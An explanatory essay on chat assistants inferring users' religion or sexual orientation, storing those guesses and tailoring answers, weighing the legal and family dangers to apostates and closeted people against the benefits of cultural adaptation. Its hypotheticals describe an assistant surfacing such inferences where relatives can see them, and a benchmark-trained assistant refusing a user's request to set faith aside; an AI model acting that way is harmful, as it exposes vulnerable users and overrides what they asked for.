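# Inferring religion and sexuality from users' writing, and the danger of tailoring answers to the result

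## What is inferred, and who is endangered by it

Large language models, which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can guess facts about people, including their religion and sexual orientation, from the way they write. Many assistants also carry information from one conversation into the next and adjust their answers to the person they seem to be talking to. Companies build these functions because tailored answers are often more useful. But a closely tailored answer could reveal that someone has left a religion without telling their family, or that someone who has not come out is gay, bisexual or transgender.

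### A question about fasting

Suppose a 23-year-old woman lives with her parents, who keep Ramadan strictly. She stopped believing two years ago but has told nobody at home, and she still fasts or appears to. One evening she asks an assistant on the family laptop how to get through a long shift without a headache while fasting.

The assistant's answer depends on who it assumes is asking. The question could have come from a believer, a nurse with fasting patients, or a colleague who wants to join in for a day. A good answer would tell any of them to drink enough before dawn, sleep, and cut down on coffee in the days before. The assistant could also tailor its answer to beliefs the user did not mention. It could open with a religious greeting, explain who is exempt from the fast, and finish with a few lines on its spiritual purpose. Or, if she had asked last month about arguments against the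 existence of God, it could offer tips on appearing observant.

Her religion, or lack of one, is a *sensitive attribute*, a trait whose disclosure can bring discrimination or violence. Sexual orientation is another. If she had written "I don't believe any more, but I have to fast", that would be *self-disclosure*, an explicit statement by the user. *Attribute inference* means guessing a trait from text that does not state it. *Cultural tailoring* means changing an answer's content, framing or tone to fit the culture or faith the user is thought to have, as the greeting and the spiritual lines do. A *memory feature* stores facts or summaries from past chats and feeds them into later ones, so it could connect last month's question about God with tonight's question about headaches.

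The Straits Times tested whether chatbots could infer a person's traits from his questions. Its journalists invented a man called Marcus, wrote questions he might ask, and gave only those questions to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. All three produced similar profiles and correctly identified many of the traits the journalists had given him, including his age, job, nationality and ethnicity. Models can make such inferences because they learn from a vast amount of human writing which word choices go with which backgrounds. The test is weak evidence about real users, since people who invent a character and then write his questions may include more clues than a real person would. The newspaper's list of traits also omits religion and sexual orientation, so the accuracy figures for those need separate treatment.

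### Guessing, storing and acting

People arguing about this subject often conflate three acts: the model guesses a trait, the system stores the guess, and the answer changes because of it. Any of these can happen without the other two, and different people can see the results of each.

A model's guess about a user may not show in its answer. The model might infer that the woman is probably Muslim and still give her the plain answer about water and coffee. Her brother, reading over her shoulder, would learn nothing about her from that answer. He could learn something by asking the assistant to describe her, which is roughly what the journalists did with Marcus.

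Storage gives the guess a life beyond the conversation. A memory feature might save the line "User observes Ramadan", or "User is no longer religious". Either line could sit there for months without affecting a single answer, and anyone who opened her account could read it. Writing a guess down can also strip it of its uncertainty. What was a probability becomes a flat sentence, with the same grammar as a fact she volunteered. (A memory feature can store volunteered facts too, so a stored religion does not prove that anyone inferred it.)

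Changing an answer is the act another person is most likely to see, because answers appear on screens and people forward them. A model can do this without a memory feature, by guessing and adapting within one conversation. It can also do it without guessing, if the woman tells the assistant that she is an atheist and asks it to bear that in mind. The contested case is *implicit personalization*, tailoring based on what the model infers about users rather than what they asked it to take into account.

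Stored inferences and tailored answers need separate remedies. Deleting a memory doesn't change an answer already on the screen, and a stored profile can still list a user's inferred religion or sexuality even if answers must stay neutral.

### What the law threatens

Sixty-five countries punish consensual sex between people of the same sex. *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90* (Stewart, 2026) gives that total as of 18 November 2026, including Indonesia, where only some local jurisdictions have such laws. The count fell from more than 90 at the start of the 2000s to 63 before rising again. ILGA World, an international federation of LGBTI organisations, also counted 65 UN member states in its *Pride Month* update, with maps dated May 2026. Since then, Niger has passed a ban and Trinidad and Tobago's has ended, so ILGA World's total would still be 65 if nothing else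 has changed.

Seven UN member states prescribe the death penalty for same-sex acts, and in five more the law is unclear on whether it applies, according to GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time*, which draws on ILGA World's data. Brunei, Iran and Mauritania were among the seven in ILGA World's 2024 edition, as summarised in MambaOnline's *Global LGBTI Equality*. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Lgbtq+ People* describes how a penal code can understate the risk. Somalia's code sets a maximum of three years in prison and Afghanistan's a maximum of two, but both countries also allow Sharia law, under which the penalty can be death.

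Prison terms are the more common threat. The Associated Press reported in *Niger military junta introduces new penal code criminalizing homosexuality* (2026) that Niger's new code sets five to ten years in prison for homosexuality, and the same penalty covers people who officiate at, witness or consent to a same-sex marriage. Such a law gives gay people's relatives and friends their own reason to keep their distance. In Mali the maximum is seven years. A court there passed the first known sentences under the new code on 26 October 2026, giving two men a year each with half of it suspended, according to queer.de's *Mali* (2026). The original charges included distributing pornographic videos, and a cybercrime prosecutor handled the case, so digital material probably helped bring the men to court.

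These laws can also change quickly. Trinidad's High Court found the country's ban unconstitutional in 2018, and an appeals court partly reversed that ruling in March 2025. On 10 November 2026, the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, the country's final court of appeal, ruled in *The Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago and others v Jason Jones* (2026) that the ban was not "reasonably justifiable". ETV Bharat's *Top UK Appeals Court Rules Gay Sex Not A Crime* (2026) notes that the ban carried up to five years in prison, though the authorities had not enforced it in recent history. In Niger, same-sex relations were legal until 11 June 2026, so a note that an assistant saved about a user in May could point to a crime in June.

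For religion the most direct offence is apostasy. An *apostate* is a person who has left a religion, whether for another faith or for none, and whether or not others know it. Humanists International's *The Freedom of Thought Report 2025* (2026) names nine countries where apostasy can carry death in all or part of the territory: Afghanistan, Brunei, Iran, Malaysia, the Maldives, Mauritania, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Yemen. Pakistan has no death sentence for apostasy but has one for blasphemy. Taking the two offences together, the same edition counts 12 countries with a possible death sentence and 65 where blasphemy can lead to prison, according to Humanists UK's *‘Traditional values’ and ‘religious freedom’ used to erode human rights* (2026). (That the second figure matches the number of countries with bans on same-sex relations is a coincidence.)

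Other counts differ. The Pew Research Center found apostasy laws of any severity in 22 countries in 2019. Baptist Standard's *Commission identifies 95 countries with blasphemy laws* reports that the U.S. Commission on International Religious Freedom found blasphemy laws in 95 countries, five of which had death as the maximum penalty. Humanists International's 2024 figures were 89 countries with blasphemy laws, seven of which had death as the maximum. Part of the difference probably comes from what each count includes, since some states punish "defamation of religion" or "hurting religious sentiments" without using the word blasphemy.

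Blasphemy laws may endanger the woman with the laptop even if she keeps quiet. Andrew Copson writes in his *Preface to the 2024 edition* of the same report that merely identifying as non-religious may count as evidence of blasphemy, and that an accusation can put a life at risk long before any trial. A wrong guess can therefore be dangerous too. If an assistant labels a believer an apostate where others can read it, the believer has to persuade them that the machine made a mistake.

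### Family, community and employer

Counts based on laws are a poor measure of what happens at home, where the woman's relatives have the easiest access to her screen. Niger had no ban on same-sex relations before June 2026, but stigma there was heavy. Humanists International concedes that its focus on laws and official discrimination leads it to underestimate social stigma.

Mubarak Bala, who wrote the foreword to the 2025 edition, was harmed first by his family and then by the state. After he publicly renounced Islam in northern Nigeria in 2014, his father arranged for a hospital to hold him in a psychiatric ward, bringing in a second doctor when the first objected that atheism is not a mental illness. Bala got out after 18 days, when a strike led the hospital to discharge all its patients. Police arrested him in 2020 over social media posts, and a court in Kano state sentenced him to 24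 years, which a later ruling cut to five. He now lives in Germany. Nigeria is not among the nine countries on the apostasy list. Unlike Bala, a hidden apostate has chosen not to speak, quite possibly with cases like his in mind.

Copson describes that choice as a "closeted existence", in which non-religious people try to avoid violence and ostracism from family or the wider community but harm their health and lose freedom. Those who speak openly also risk their jobs. Some countries take parental rights away from people the authorities know to be atheists. Humanists International warns that where religious family courts are nominally optional, opting out can raise suspicion of apostasy.

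The pattern is much the same for a *closeted user*, someone who keeps their sexual orientation or gender identity from some or all of the people around them. *Outing* is revealing it without their consent. Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, list possible consequences ranging from emotional distress and the loss of work or schooling to torture, sexual assault and killing. Neighbours matter here too, since in a 2023 Afrobarometer survey cited by queer.de, six per cent of respondents in Mali said they would accept a homosexual person next door.

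All these people are possible *observers*, meaning anyone other than the user who sees an answer, a stored profile or a message the assistant wrote. Someone can be an observer without looking for anything, such as a brother who borrows the laptop to check a train time and sees an answer.

### Hidden among the majority

Most discussions of fairness toward minorities concern people whom others can identify. A Sikh family in a mostly Christian town may face hostility, but the neighbours usually know that the family is Sikh, so an assistant that adapts to that fact tells them nothing new. Apostates and closeted users, by contrast, share the names, homes, holidays and turns of phrase of the people they are hiding from, and their safety depends on others continuing to mistake them for members of the majority.

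More accurate inference would not remove the problem, and for the woman it could make things worse. If the assistant mistakes her for a believer, it gives her advice she does not want, but her disbelief stays hidden. If it correctly infers that she is not a believer and its answers show this, it may do her far more harm.

People's silence about their religion or sexuality also makes the harm hard to measure. Many methods for checking whether an algorithm treats groups fairly compare its results across groups, so they require knowing who belongs to each one. Tomasev and colleagues call sexual orientation and gender identity "unobserved characteristics", often missing from the data and sometimes impossible to measure, and they suggest that lessons from these cases could carry over to religion. Asking people for the missing data would require them to disclose what they are trying to keep private.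 Humanists International cautions that in countries where non-religious people seem scarce, they may be censoring themselves. A developer that hears no complaints from apostates in such a country has therefore learned very little about whether its assistant is safe for them.

People hold three views on what the assistant should do with the question about fasting. Some want it to adapt to the user, because an answer that ignores faith and culture fails many people who want them taken into account. Others want it to infer nothing about religion or sexuality. A third group wants it to ask about the trait when it matters and show users whatever it has inferred. They disagree about how accurate the guesses are, what assistants store, whether answers really change, how exposure would happen, and whether technical and legal safeguards work.

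## The case for adapting answers to a user's faith and culture

People who want assistants to adapt to faith and culture argue that an unadapted answer already reflects a culture, usually that of secular, English-speaking countries. Users seldom mention their background when they ask for help, so an assistant that never infers it from context will give many of them advice meant for somebody else. On this view, a good assistant is like a doctor who brings up fasting with a diabetic Muslim patient before Ramadan, or a teacher who picks examples the class will recognise.

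### A mortgage and a last illness

Suppose a man asks how to buy his first flat. The usual advice is to compare fixed and variable mortgages and look for the lowest interest rate. If he is a Muslim who believes that his religion forbids paying interest, he can't use this advice. He needs to know about home finance based on sale or rent. In one common contract, the bank buys the flat and resells it to him at a higher price, fixed at the start, which he pays in instalments. In another, he and the bank own the flat together, and he pays rent on the bank's share while gradually buying it out. He also needs to know that these contracts can cost more than a mortgage, and that Muslim scholars disagree about whether a buyer with no alternative may take an ordinary one. An assistant could tell every buyer all this, but if it covered every religion's rules on debt, he would have trouble finding the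 part he needs.

Faith can change which end-of-life care options a person will consider. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI advice fits the faith a user professes. In one scenario, a Catholic user's father is dying of pancreatic cancer in a place where assisted dying is legal. The user holds the father's medical proxy, both siblings favour an assisted death, and the family meets on Friday. The marking guide follows Catholic teaching. Advice that helps bring about the death gets the lowest score, and advice that only states the Church's prohibition and sends the user to a priest gets zero at best.

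OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra earned full marks with its first answer after being told in one line that the user was a practising Catholic. It explained that refusing assisted death did not mean leaving the father in agony, focused on his own wishes for the days before the meeting, and suggested calling a priest for the anointing of the sick. A secular answer could have covered the palliative care just as well, but it probably wouldn't have suggested a priest.

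### What an unadapted answer assumes

Most of the evidence that default answers lean towards certain countries comes from giving models survey questions. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, which they later extended to newer models, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) gave five versions of OpenAI's GPT ten questions from two large international values surveys. Social scientists use these questions to place countries on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed the models on this map and measured their distance from 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The answers of all five versions resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

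Those models date from 2020 to 2024. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave a different survey to eight models and compared the answers with those of six countries. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, came closest to the United States, but Llama 3.1 and the older GPT-4 came closest to Iran. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were further from China than from any other country in the comparison, so the pattern doesn't follow the developer's nationality.

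People don't usually ask an assistant to fill in a survey, so advice is a more direct test. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three models ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, framed for users in ten countries. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (the group comes first) to 5 (the individual comes first). The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey data for the same countries, and the gap for Nigeria was 1.85 points. But the gap was close to zero on a dilemma between religion and career. The two scoring models agreed only moderately, and some survey items matched the dilemmas poorly (the study compared advice on arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce), so the direction of the overall gap is more believable than its size.

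For religion, the complaint is mostly that answers leave it out. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested 27 models on 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty, most of them from real ChatGPT conversations. None of the questions asked about religion. Although any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader earned full credit, the models mentioned religion less than a sample of 1,125 US adults expected. In informal trials, the models often suggested talking to a friend, teacher or coach but rarely to a priest or imam. "Secularism is not necessarily neutrality", the researchers write. They chose the 150 questions from a pool of 343 because these showed the largest mismatch, so the results show that the omission exists but not how common it is.

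*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) asked models about leaving one religion for another, then about the reverse move, without giving them any information about the user. The models were repeatedly more positive about some conversions than about their opposites. The paper doesn't judge whether this is bias, since religions differ in how they treat newcomers, but the result weakens the idea that a model treats all faiths alike when it has no user profile.

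### Steerable pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), is the best-known proposal for replacing a single default. They call a model *steerably pluralistic* if it answers a question in a way that faithfully reflects a given attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value. They contrast this with a model that lays out every reasonable answer, and with one whose answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. They want steerability because a model tied too tightly to one set of values is of little use to people who don't share them.

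A model can change its answers a great deal without getting any closer to the people it is supposed to reflect. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a test for this:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

Here $P_H^g$ is the pattern of answers that people in group $g$ give, $P_0$ is the model's default pattern, $P_{s=g}$ is its pattern when steered towards the group, and $D$ is a measure of distance. A positive result means steering brought the model closer to the group. According to the paper, steering should also leave answers largely unchanged where groups don't differ. By that standard, an assistant that infers that the woman fasting on her shift is Muslim should still give her the same advice about water and coffee.

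The definition of steerable pluralism doesn't specify who picks the attribute. The user, the developer or a government could pick it, or the model could pick it based on a guess. Someone can consistently support letting users choose and oppose letting the model guess.

### How far steering works

The simplest method is *cultural prompting*, or instructing a model to answer as a person from a particular country. It cut GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries and territories by about a third. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from the same test on five models that anyone can download.

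| Model | Average distance, no country given | Average distance, country given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | Tao and colleagues |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | Tao and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 | Eren and colleagues |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | Eren and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.09 | 2.01 | Eren and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.15 | 1.78 | Eren and colleagues |

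Results for individual countries varied widely around these averages. The prompt improved GPT-4o's match for 71 per cent of countries and territories. It cut the model's distance from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan, but raised it from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland. Similarly, when Luther and Brown asked for French answers, all eight models landed closer to the United States than to France. Cultural prompting seems to help most where the default is furthest off, and it can make the match worse where the default was already close. Eren and colleagues caution that a better position on a map built from ten multiple-choice questions need not mean better behaviour in open conversation.

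Telling a model to play a Jordanian is also different from a user mentioning that she is from Jordan. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, using 101 survey questions and four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' default answers differed from those of the relevant country by roughly 0.31 to 0.37. When a user said "I am from" that country, the gap narrowed by at most 0.038, and for one model it widened slightly. Asking the model to predict how someone from the country would answer worked better for three of the four, narrowing the gap by up to 0.075. All four models' answers shifted most readily on religion. So the models have usable information about how religious different countries are, but they apply little of it to a user who only mentions where she comes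 from.

The strongest evidence for adapting to faith comes from Kadous and colleagues, who gave five recent models 555 dilemmas from seven religious traditions and one secular one. Two models, one of which was also among the five under test, scored the advice from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1. When the user's tradition was not stated, the models gave advice in which, the researchers write, "rulings become options and guilt becomes something to dissolve", and two traditions scored below zero. Adding one line that identified the user as a practising adherent raised the score for Sunni Islam by about half a point and cut the gap between the best-served and worst-served traditions from 0.55 to 0.31. The researchers call the gain from that line the *recognition gap*, because the models could largely help these believers but did not detect when they should.

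That result supports the view that context matters. It is weaker support for inferring a user's faith, because the models in the experiment were told it accurately. A model that guesses will sometimes be wrong, so it will probably gain less.

### Localization by country

In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI says that AI needs to be locally relevant, which includes "reflecting cultural norms and values", and describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. OpenAI allows localization to change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and requires ChatGPT to tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons. The company also promises to safeguard users' privacy and not to let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance.

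Everyone who uses the Estonian version gets the same setting, so this kind of adaptation doesn't require guessing about individual users. But someone has to decide what the local values are. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* cites a report by the news site Semafor that OpenAI is working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version for the United Arab Emirates, which would speak the local dialect and might restrict some content. According to one of Semafor's sources, the country wants the chatbot to project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The head of G42 is also the country's national security adviser. People whose beliefs or relationships put them at odds with their government have little reason to want an assistant that reflects official values, even if it speaks their dialect well.

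### The reply to the privacy worry

Supporters of adaptation respond to fears about what an assistant might infer by arguing that models pick up clues about users whether or not anyone wants them to, as The Straits Times showed with an invented person named Marcus. They say that telling a model to ignore those clues doesn't prevent the inference, and that it loses the better answers most users would benefit from. Ignoring context also harms people, they argue, often members of minorities, such as a Muslim in a mostly secular country who keeps getting mortgage advice he can't use.

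Users may be less troubled by inferences than privacy researchers expect. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Park and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories, and asked 18 regular users to rate 215 of those inferences. Average comfort was about 4 out of 5, and participants reported more curiosity than distress. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One participant called an inference from legal records that related to gender identity "a little bit of a violation" and mentioned the political climate. Comfort also depended on who would use the information, averaging 3.75 for the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf.

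The researchers recruited regular ChatGPT users, not people with something to hide, and participants could look at the inferences without showing them to anyone. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence of how the woman with the family laptop would feel if her brother saw one. The argument that inference happens anyway is also incomplete, because a model can guess a trait and still keep it out of the answer. The argument from minorities is stronger, because the harm to the man buying a flat is real and he may never learn that he had other options. But his loss and her danger differ so much in severity that we can't decide whether to tailor answers just by counting how many users gain.

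### The average member is not the person asking

Suppose nine in ten people in a country say that God is very important in their lives. A model that treated every user there as a firm believer would look accurate against the survey but would misjudge the remaining tenth every time. Some research builds this problem into its tasks. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) includes a task in which the model must predict a demographic group's most common answer, so a dissenter's answer counts as an error. Wedgwood and colleagues warn that their benchmark concerns aggregates and not any individual's beliefs, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that using broad attributes risks stereotyping people or "flattening" their views. Opponents of inference call this essentializing, which means treating people as if their membership of a group settled what they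 believe or want.

Models can also be wrong about a culture's average. The three models in Jeripity Venkata's study gave Japanese users more group-minded advice than the survey data supports, probably because their training text contains outdated descriptions of Japan.

Kadous and colleagues avoid averages by judging advice against each tradition's own texts, but a user's version of the tradition may differ from those texts. In the scenario about the dying father, the user responds to the model's first answer by asking it to "set the faith aside for a second". The model's second answer is that the father's own choice carries great weight in secular ethics, and its score falls from +1 to −1. The lower score is fair if the user is a believer under pressure from siblings. But if the user is quietly leaving the Church, the model did what the user asked, and an assistant trained to score well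 would have refused.

Supporters of adaptation can reply that group membership is only a starting point, and that an assistant should revise its picture of a person as it learns more about them. That is a good answer for most users, but a much weaker one for someone who has secretly left her faith and still lives outwardly like the believers around her. Unless she lets something slip, the more the assistant learns about her outward life, the more confident it will be that she is a believer.

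## The case against inferring religion or sexuality

Most opponents would object to an assistant that guesses its users' religion or sexuality even if it always guessed right. They have four complaints: that a guess can invade privacy, that it takes information out of the setting where the user shared it, that it endangers a few people for the convenience of many, and that it treats people as examples of their group. Someone can accept any one of these complaints and reject the rest, and the four don't all support the same rule.

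### Private conclusions from harmless facts

A language model can reveal something private by repeating a fact from its training data, such as a home address, or by inferring a fact the data doesn't contain. The person affected may not notice the difference, but the two problems need different remedies. A developer can reduce leaks by removing personal details from the data. Even then, a model could still guess the religion of the woman with the family laptop from her question about headaches alone, because the guess relies on patterns in what other people wrote.

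The problem predates chat assistants. *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, by Rumbold and Wilson, begins with Radar, an app the charity Samaritans launched in 2014. Radar monitored the tweets of everybody a user followed on Twitter and alerted the user to signs of distress or suicidal thoughts. The charity meant well and the tweets were public, but the people who wrote them hadn't signed up for the app, and it sent its conclusions about their state of mind to someone who followed them.

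Rumbold and Wilson think that people who publish information can keep a right to privacy over what others infer from it. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) recounts their main example. Annabel, a famous actress, posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that it shows she has a rare genetic disorder. A researcher called Brian works this out and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think he violates her privacy, even though she published the DNA herself, because she never meant to reveal the disorder.

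Mainz disagrees. He argues that anyone who has obtained information legitimately can infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy, which he calls the Inference Principle. In his example, Jones bores his neighbour Tim with details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and discovers that owners of that truck are very likely to vote Republican, so he now knows something Jones wanted to hide. Mainz considers each step acceptable and can't see where a violation would occur. He also argues that the opposite view has a strange consequence. If Tim already knew about the correlation and knew he couldn't help drawing the conclusion, he would have to put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones mentioned the truck.

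This is a good argument, but it is narrower than it seems. Mainz sets aside incorrect inferences and information obtained by deception, and he allows that using an inference may be wrong even when making it is not. Other philosophers reject the principle itself. Lauritz Munch, whom Mainz cites, sees no privacy-related difference between learning a fact with an X-ray device and learning it from statistics. Even if Mainz is right, he has defended only making the guess, and an assistant that writes the guess into a memory or shows it in an answer needs a separate defence.

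Wachter and Mittelstadt avoid much of this dispute in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* because their argument doesn't require every inference to be a violation. They want organisations to justify high-risk inferences before drawing them at scale. By their definition, an inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a reputation, or if it is hard to verify and used in an important decision. An organisation would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for such inferences, why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The damage to privacy would have to be proportionate to the expected benefit, and the organisation couldn't be the only judge of that. People could then challenge inferences they thought unreasonable. Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that European data protection law,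 as it stood in 2019, gave people control over the data they provided but very little over what others inferred from it.

The proposal would treat a guess about someone's faith differently depending on the question. The woman's faith is irrelevant to her headaches, since the advice about water and coffee is the same for everyone. The man buying a flat may be unable to use an ordinary mortgage because of his faith, so guessing it is relevant, but the company would still have to show that it had an acceptable basis for the guess and that such guesses were reliable.

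The right to challenge an inference is less help to people who are hiding their religion or sexuality. If the assistant has correctly inferred that the woman no longer believes, she can't honestly call the inference inaccurate. She could call it invasive, but that would mean discussing her disbelief with a company, possibly from an account her family can open. She therefore has to rely on the company justifying the inference before making it.

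### The setting a fact came from

Almost everybody thinks a patient loses privacy when a doctor passes test results to the patient's employer, but not when the doctor passes them to a specialist. The theory of *contextual integrity* explains this difference by the norms of the setting in which people share information. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) uses the theory to argue that surveillance in public places can violate privacy, even though the people being watched are in plain view. On Nissenbaum's account, privacy means that information is shared according to those norms, so much sharing involves no loss of privacy.

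A later version, Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any movement of information by its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which it moves, such as confidentiality. A change in any of these can break a norm. Here is the woman's question about fasting next to an answer that her brother reads, in which the assistant has offered her tips on appearing observant:

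| | Her question | The answer her brother reads |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman | The assistant |
| Recipient | The assistant | Her brother |
| Type of information | How to avoid a headache while fasting | Whether she believes |
| Terms | In order to get advice | None that she agreed to |

Only the subject is the same. This is why "she typed it herself" is a poor defence of what appears on the screen.

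Nissenbaum describes a food chain in which organisations derive richer information from simpler information, and asks whether the norms for the simpler kind are enough for the richer kind. She thinks her theory can deal with that question, but she worries more about raw traces such as mouse clicks and GPS coordinates, which seem to mean nothing on their own and so escape privacy norms altogether. A person's ordinary choice of words may be a similar case, because people have hardly any firm ideas about who may draw conclusions from it, although they do have firm ideas about who may repeat a confession.

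It is also unclear which setting a chat assistant belongs to. Diamantis explains in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that an analyst applying the theory to a new technology finds an older setting that resembles it and checks whether the information moves as it would there. If it doesn't, the analyst asks whether the change serves the purposes of the setting or wider moral values. Scholars have compared search engines to public libraries in this way. But an assistant answering a question about Ramadan could be compared to a librarian, a nurse, a friend or a religious adviser. A librarian doesn't need to know a reader's faith, while a religious adviser would normally assume it. Diamantis predicts that in court the freedom to choose a comparison would favour companies, which have more money and more practice at arguing for the one that suits them.

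A worse problem is that the norms themselves may endanger an apostate. In a household where parents expect to know whether their children still pray, an assistant that let a father learn his daughter had stopped would be following local custom. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, whom Diamantis quotes, warn that an analysis based on norms can miss the privacy concerns of vulnerable people. Nissenbaum can fairly answer that only legitimate norms count, but then the daughter's safety settles the matter and the custom no longer plays a part. Wachter and Mittelstadt make a related point about the law, that a practice doesn't become justifiable because people have come to expect it. Contextual integrity is very useful for showing what changed when an inference surfaced, but less useful for deciding whether the change was acceptable to anyone but the majority.

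### Small gains and large losses

Suppose a million people use an assistant that tailors answers to the faith it infers, and each of them gains one unit of convenience. The tailoring also exposes 50 of them, who each lose 10,000 units. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The total gain is a million units and the total loss is 500,000, so the average user is better off by half a unit. The harm would barely show in user ratings either. If all 50 dropped their rating from five stars to one, the average would fall by 0.0002 stars.

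Well-meant systems can fail in this way. Tomasev and colleagues describe a model for identifying patients likely to benefit from drugs that prevent HIV. In its developers' tests, it caught 46.4 per cent of future cases among men and none among women, a difference that a single overall figure would not show. They also discuss software that identifies LGBTQ+ patients from doctors' notes so that researchers can check the quality of their care. The software might also identify patients who have not told their doctors, which could out them.

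Tomasev and colleagues point to alternatives that include methods for limiting the worst risk to any group, even when nobody knows who belongs to which. With these methods, the million small conveniences can't outweigh what happens to the 50. "Queer people" may be too coarse a group for this purpose, because the risks can differ between gay, bisexual, lesbian and transgender people, and a policy that helps some of them may hurt others.

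A worst-case rule, applied strictly, would forbid too much. Any answer about same-sex relationships could expose the person who asked for it, but an assistant that refused to discuss the subject would abandon the people who most need somewhere to ask. Failing to tailor an answer can also cause harm. A diabetic who fasts without medical advice may be seriously harmed, and the right warning could prevent it.

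But the people on the two sides are not equally able to ask for what they need. The diabetic can get a tailored answer by mentioning Ramadan and diabetes, while the apostate can't explain why she needs to opt out of tailoring without revealing her apostasy. A developer can't exempt only the users at risk either, since it would have to infer who they are. Any protection for them therefore has to apply to everyone by default, even though this disadvantages people like the man buying a flat. Still, of the four complaints, this one depends least on philosophy and is probably the hardest to answer. But it concerns what an assistant lets other people see, so it gives little reason to object to a guess that stays inside the model and affects nothing.

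### The majority's view, assigned to the dissenter

An assistant that essentializes doesn't only misjudge dissenters again and again. It also takes sides in their community's arguments, usually without saying so.

A gay student from a devout Catholic family might ask an assistant how to stop worrying about disappointing his parents, without mentioning religion or sexuality. If the assistant infers that he is Catholic, it may suggest talking to the parish priest and offer thoughts on honouring one's parents. That could be good advice for many Catholics, but it may repeat what he already hears at home, from the one place where he hoped to hear something else. If the assistant infers that he is gay, it may bring up coming out, and anyone who sees the screen will learn why he is worried.

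Labelling a person's sexuality can also change what a model writes about the rest of their life. For *Queer People are People First* (2023), Dhingra, Jayashanker and colleagues took about 200 short biographies from Wikipedia, removed names and gendered words, and asked a version of GPT-3.5 to write two more lines of each. They then repeated this with an added sentence saying that the subject was a straight man, a straight woman, a gay man or a lesbian woman. In one example, about a business figure, the model wrote about business success when the subject was straight, but mainly about philanthropy and promoting inclusivity when the subject was a lesbian. The researchers also scored how closely the continuations for each label resembled those written with no label, with higher scores meaning a closer match. Continuations for straight men were the closest, averaging 0.43, followed by straight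 women at 0.39, gay men at 0.35 and lesbian women at 0.33.

The experiment used a model that is now several generations old, and it did not test inference because the researchers told the model the trait. The subjects were also third parties rather than users asking for help. Still, the results suggest that one fact about identity can change which other facts a model mentions. That could make an answer less useful to a lesbian who only wants help with a business plan.

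Some critics doubt that sexuality is a category a machine could validly predict, and the best-known dispute about this concerned faces. In a study published in 2018, Wang and Kosinski trained a classifier on photographs of white Americans from dating sites and Facebook. Shown one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, it gave the gay man the higher score 81 per cent of the time. For women it was right 71 per cent of the time, and human judges managed 61 per cent for men and 54 for women. Wang and Kosinski took the results as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and sexual orientation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that the classifier might be detecting glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angles, and showed that eight yes-or-no questions about grooming and lifestyle predicted women's orientation about as well as the classifier did. Gelman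 and colleagues objected to sorting everyone into gay and straight, and noted that the classifier would be of little use in the general population, where gay people are a minority. Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work on 20,910 dating photographs and reported accuracy of 68 per cent for men and 77 per cent for women. Heavily blurred images still gave 63 and 72 per cent, which makes it doubtful that the shape of the face explains most of the result. But camera angle didn't correlate with orientation, and changes of make-up and glasses didn't alter the predictions, so Leuner left the cause open. Tomasev and colleagues go further than these criticisms of the method, arguing that such traits are sometimes impossible to measure because people's sexual and gender identities can change over time and between social settings.

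Even an invalid prediction can do damage. The psychologist Alexander Todorov, one of the study's critics, warned that just talking about such tools might encourage repressive governments to try them.

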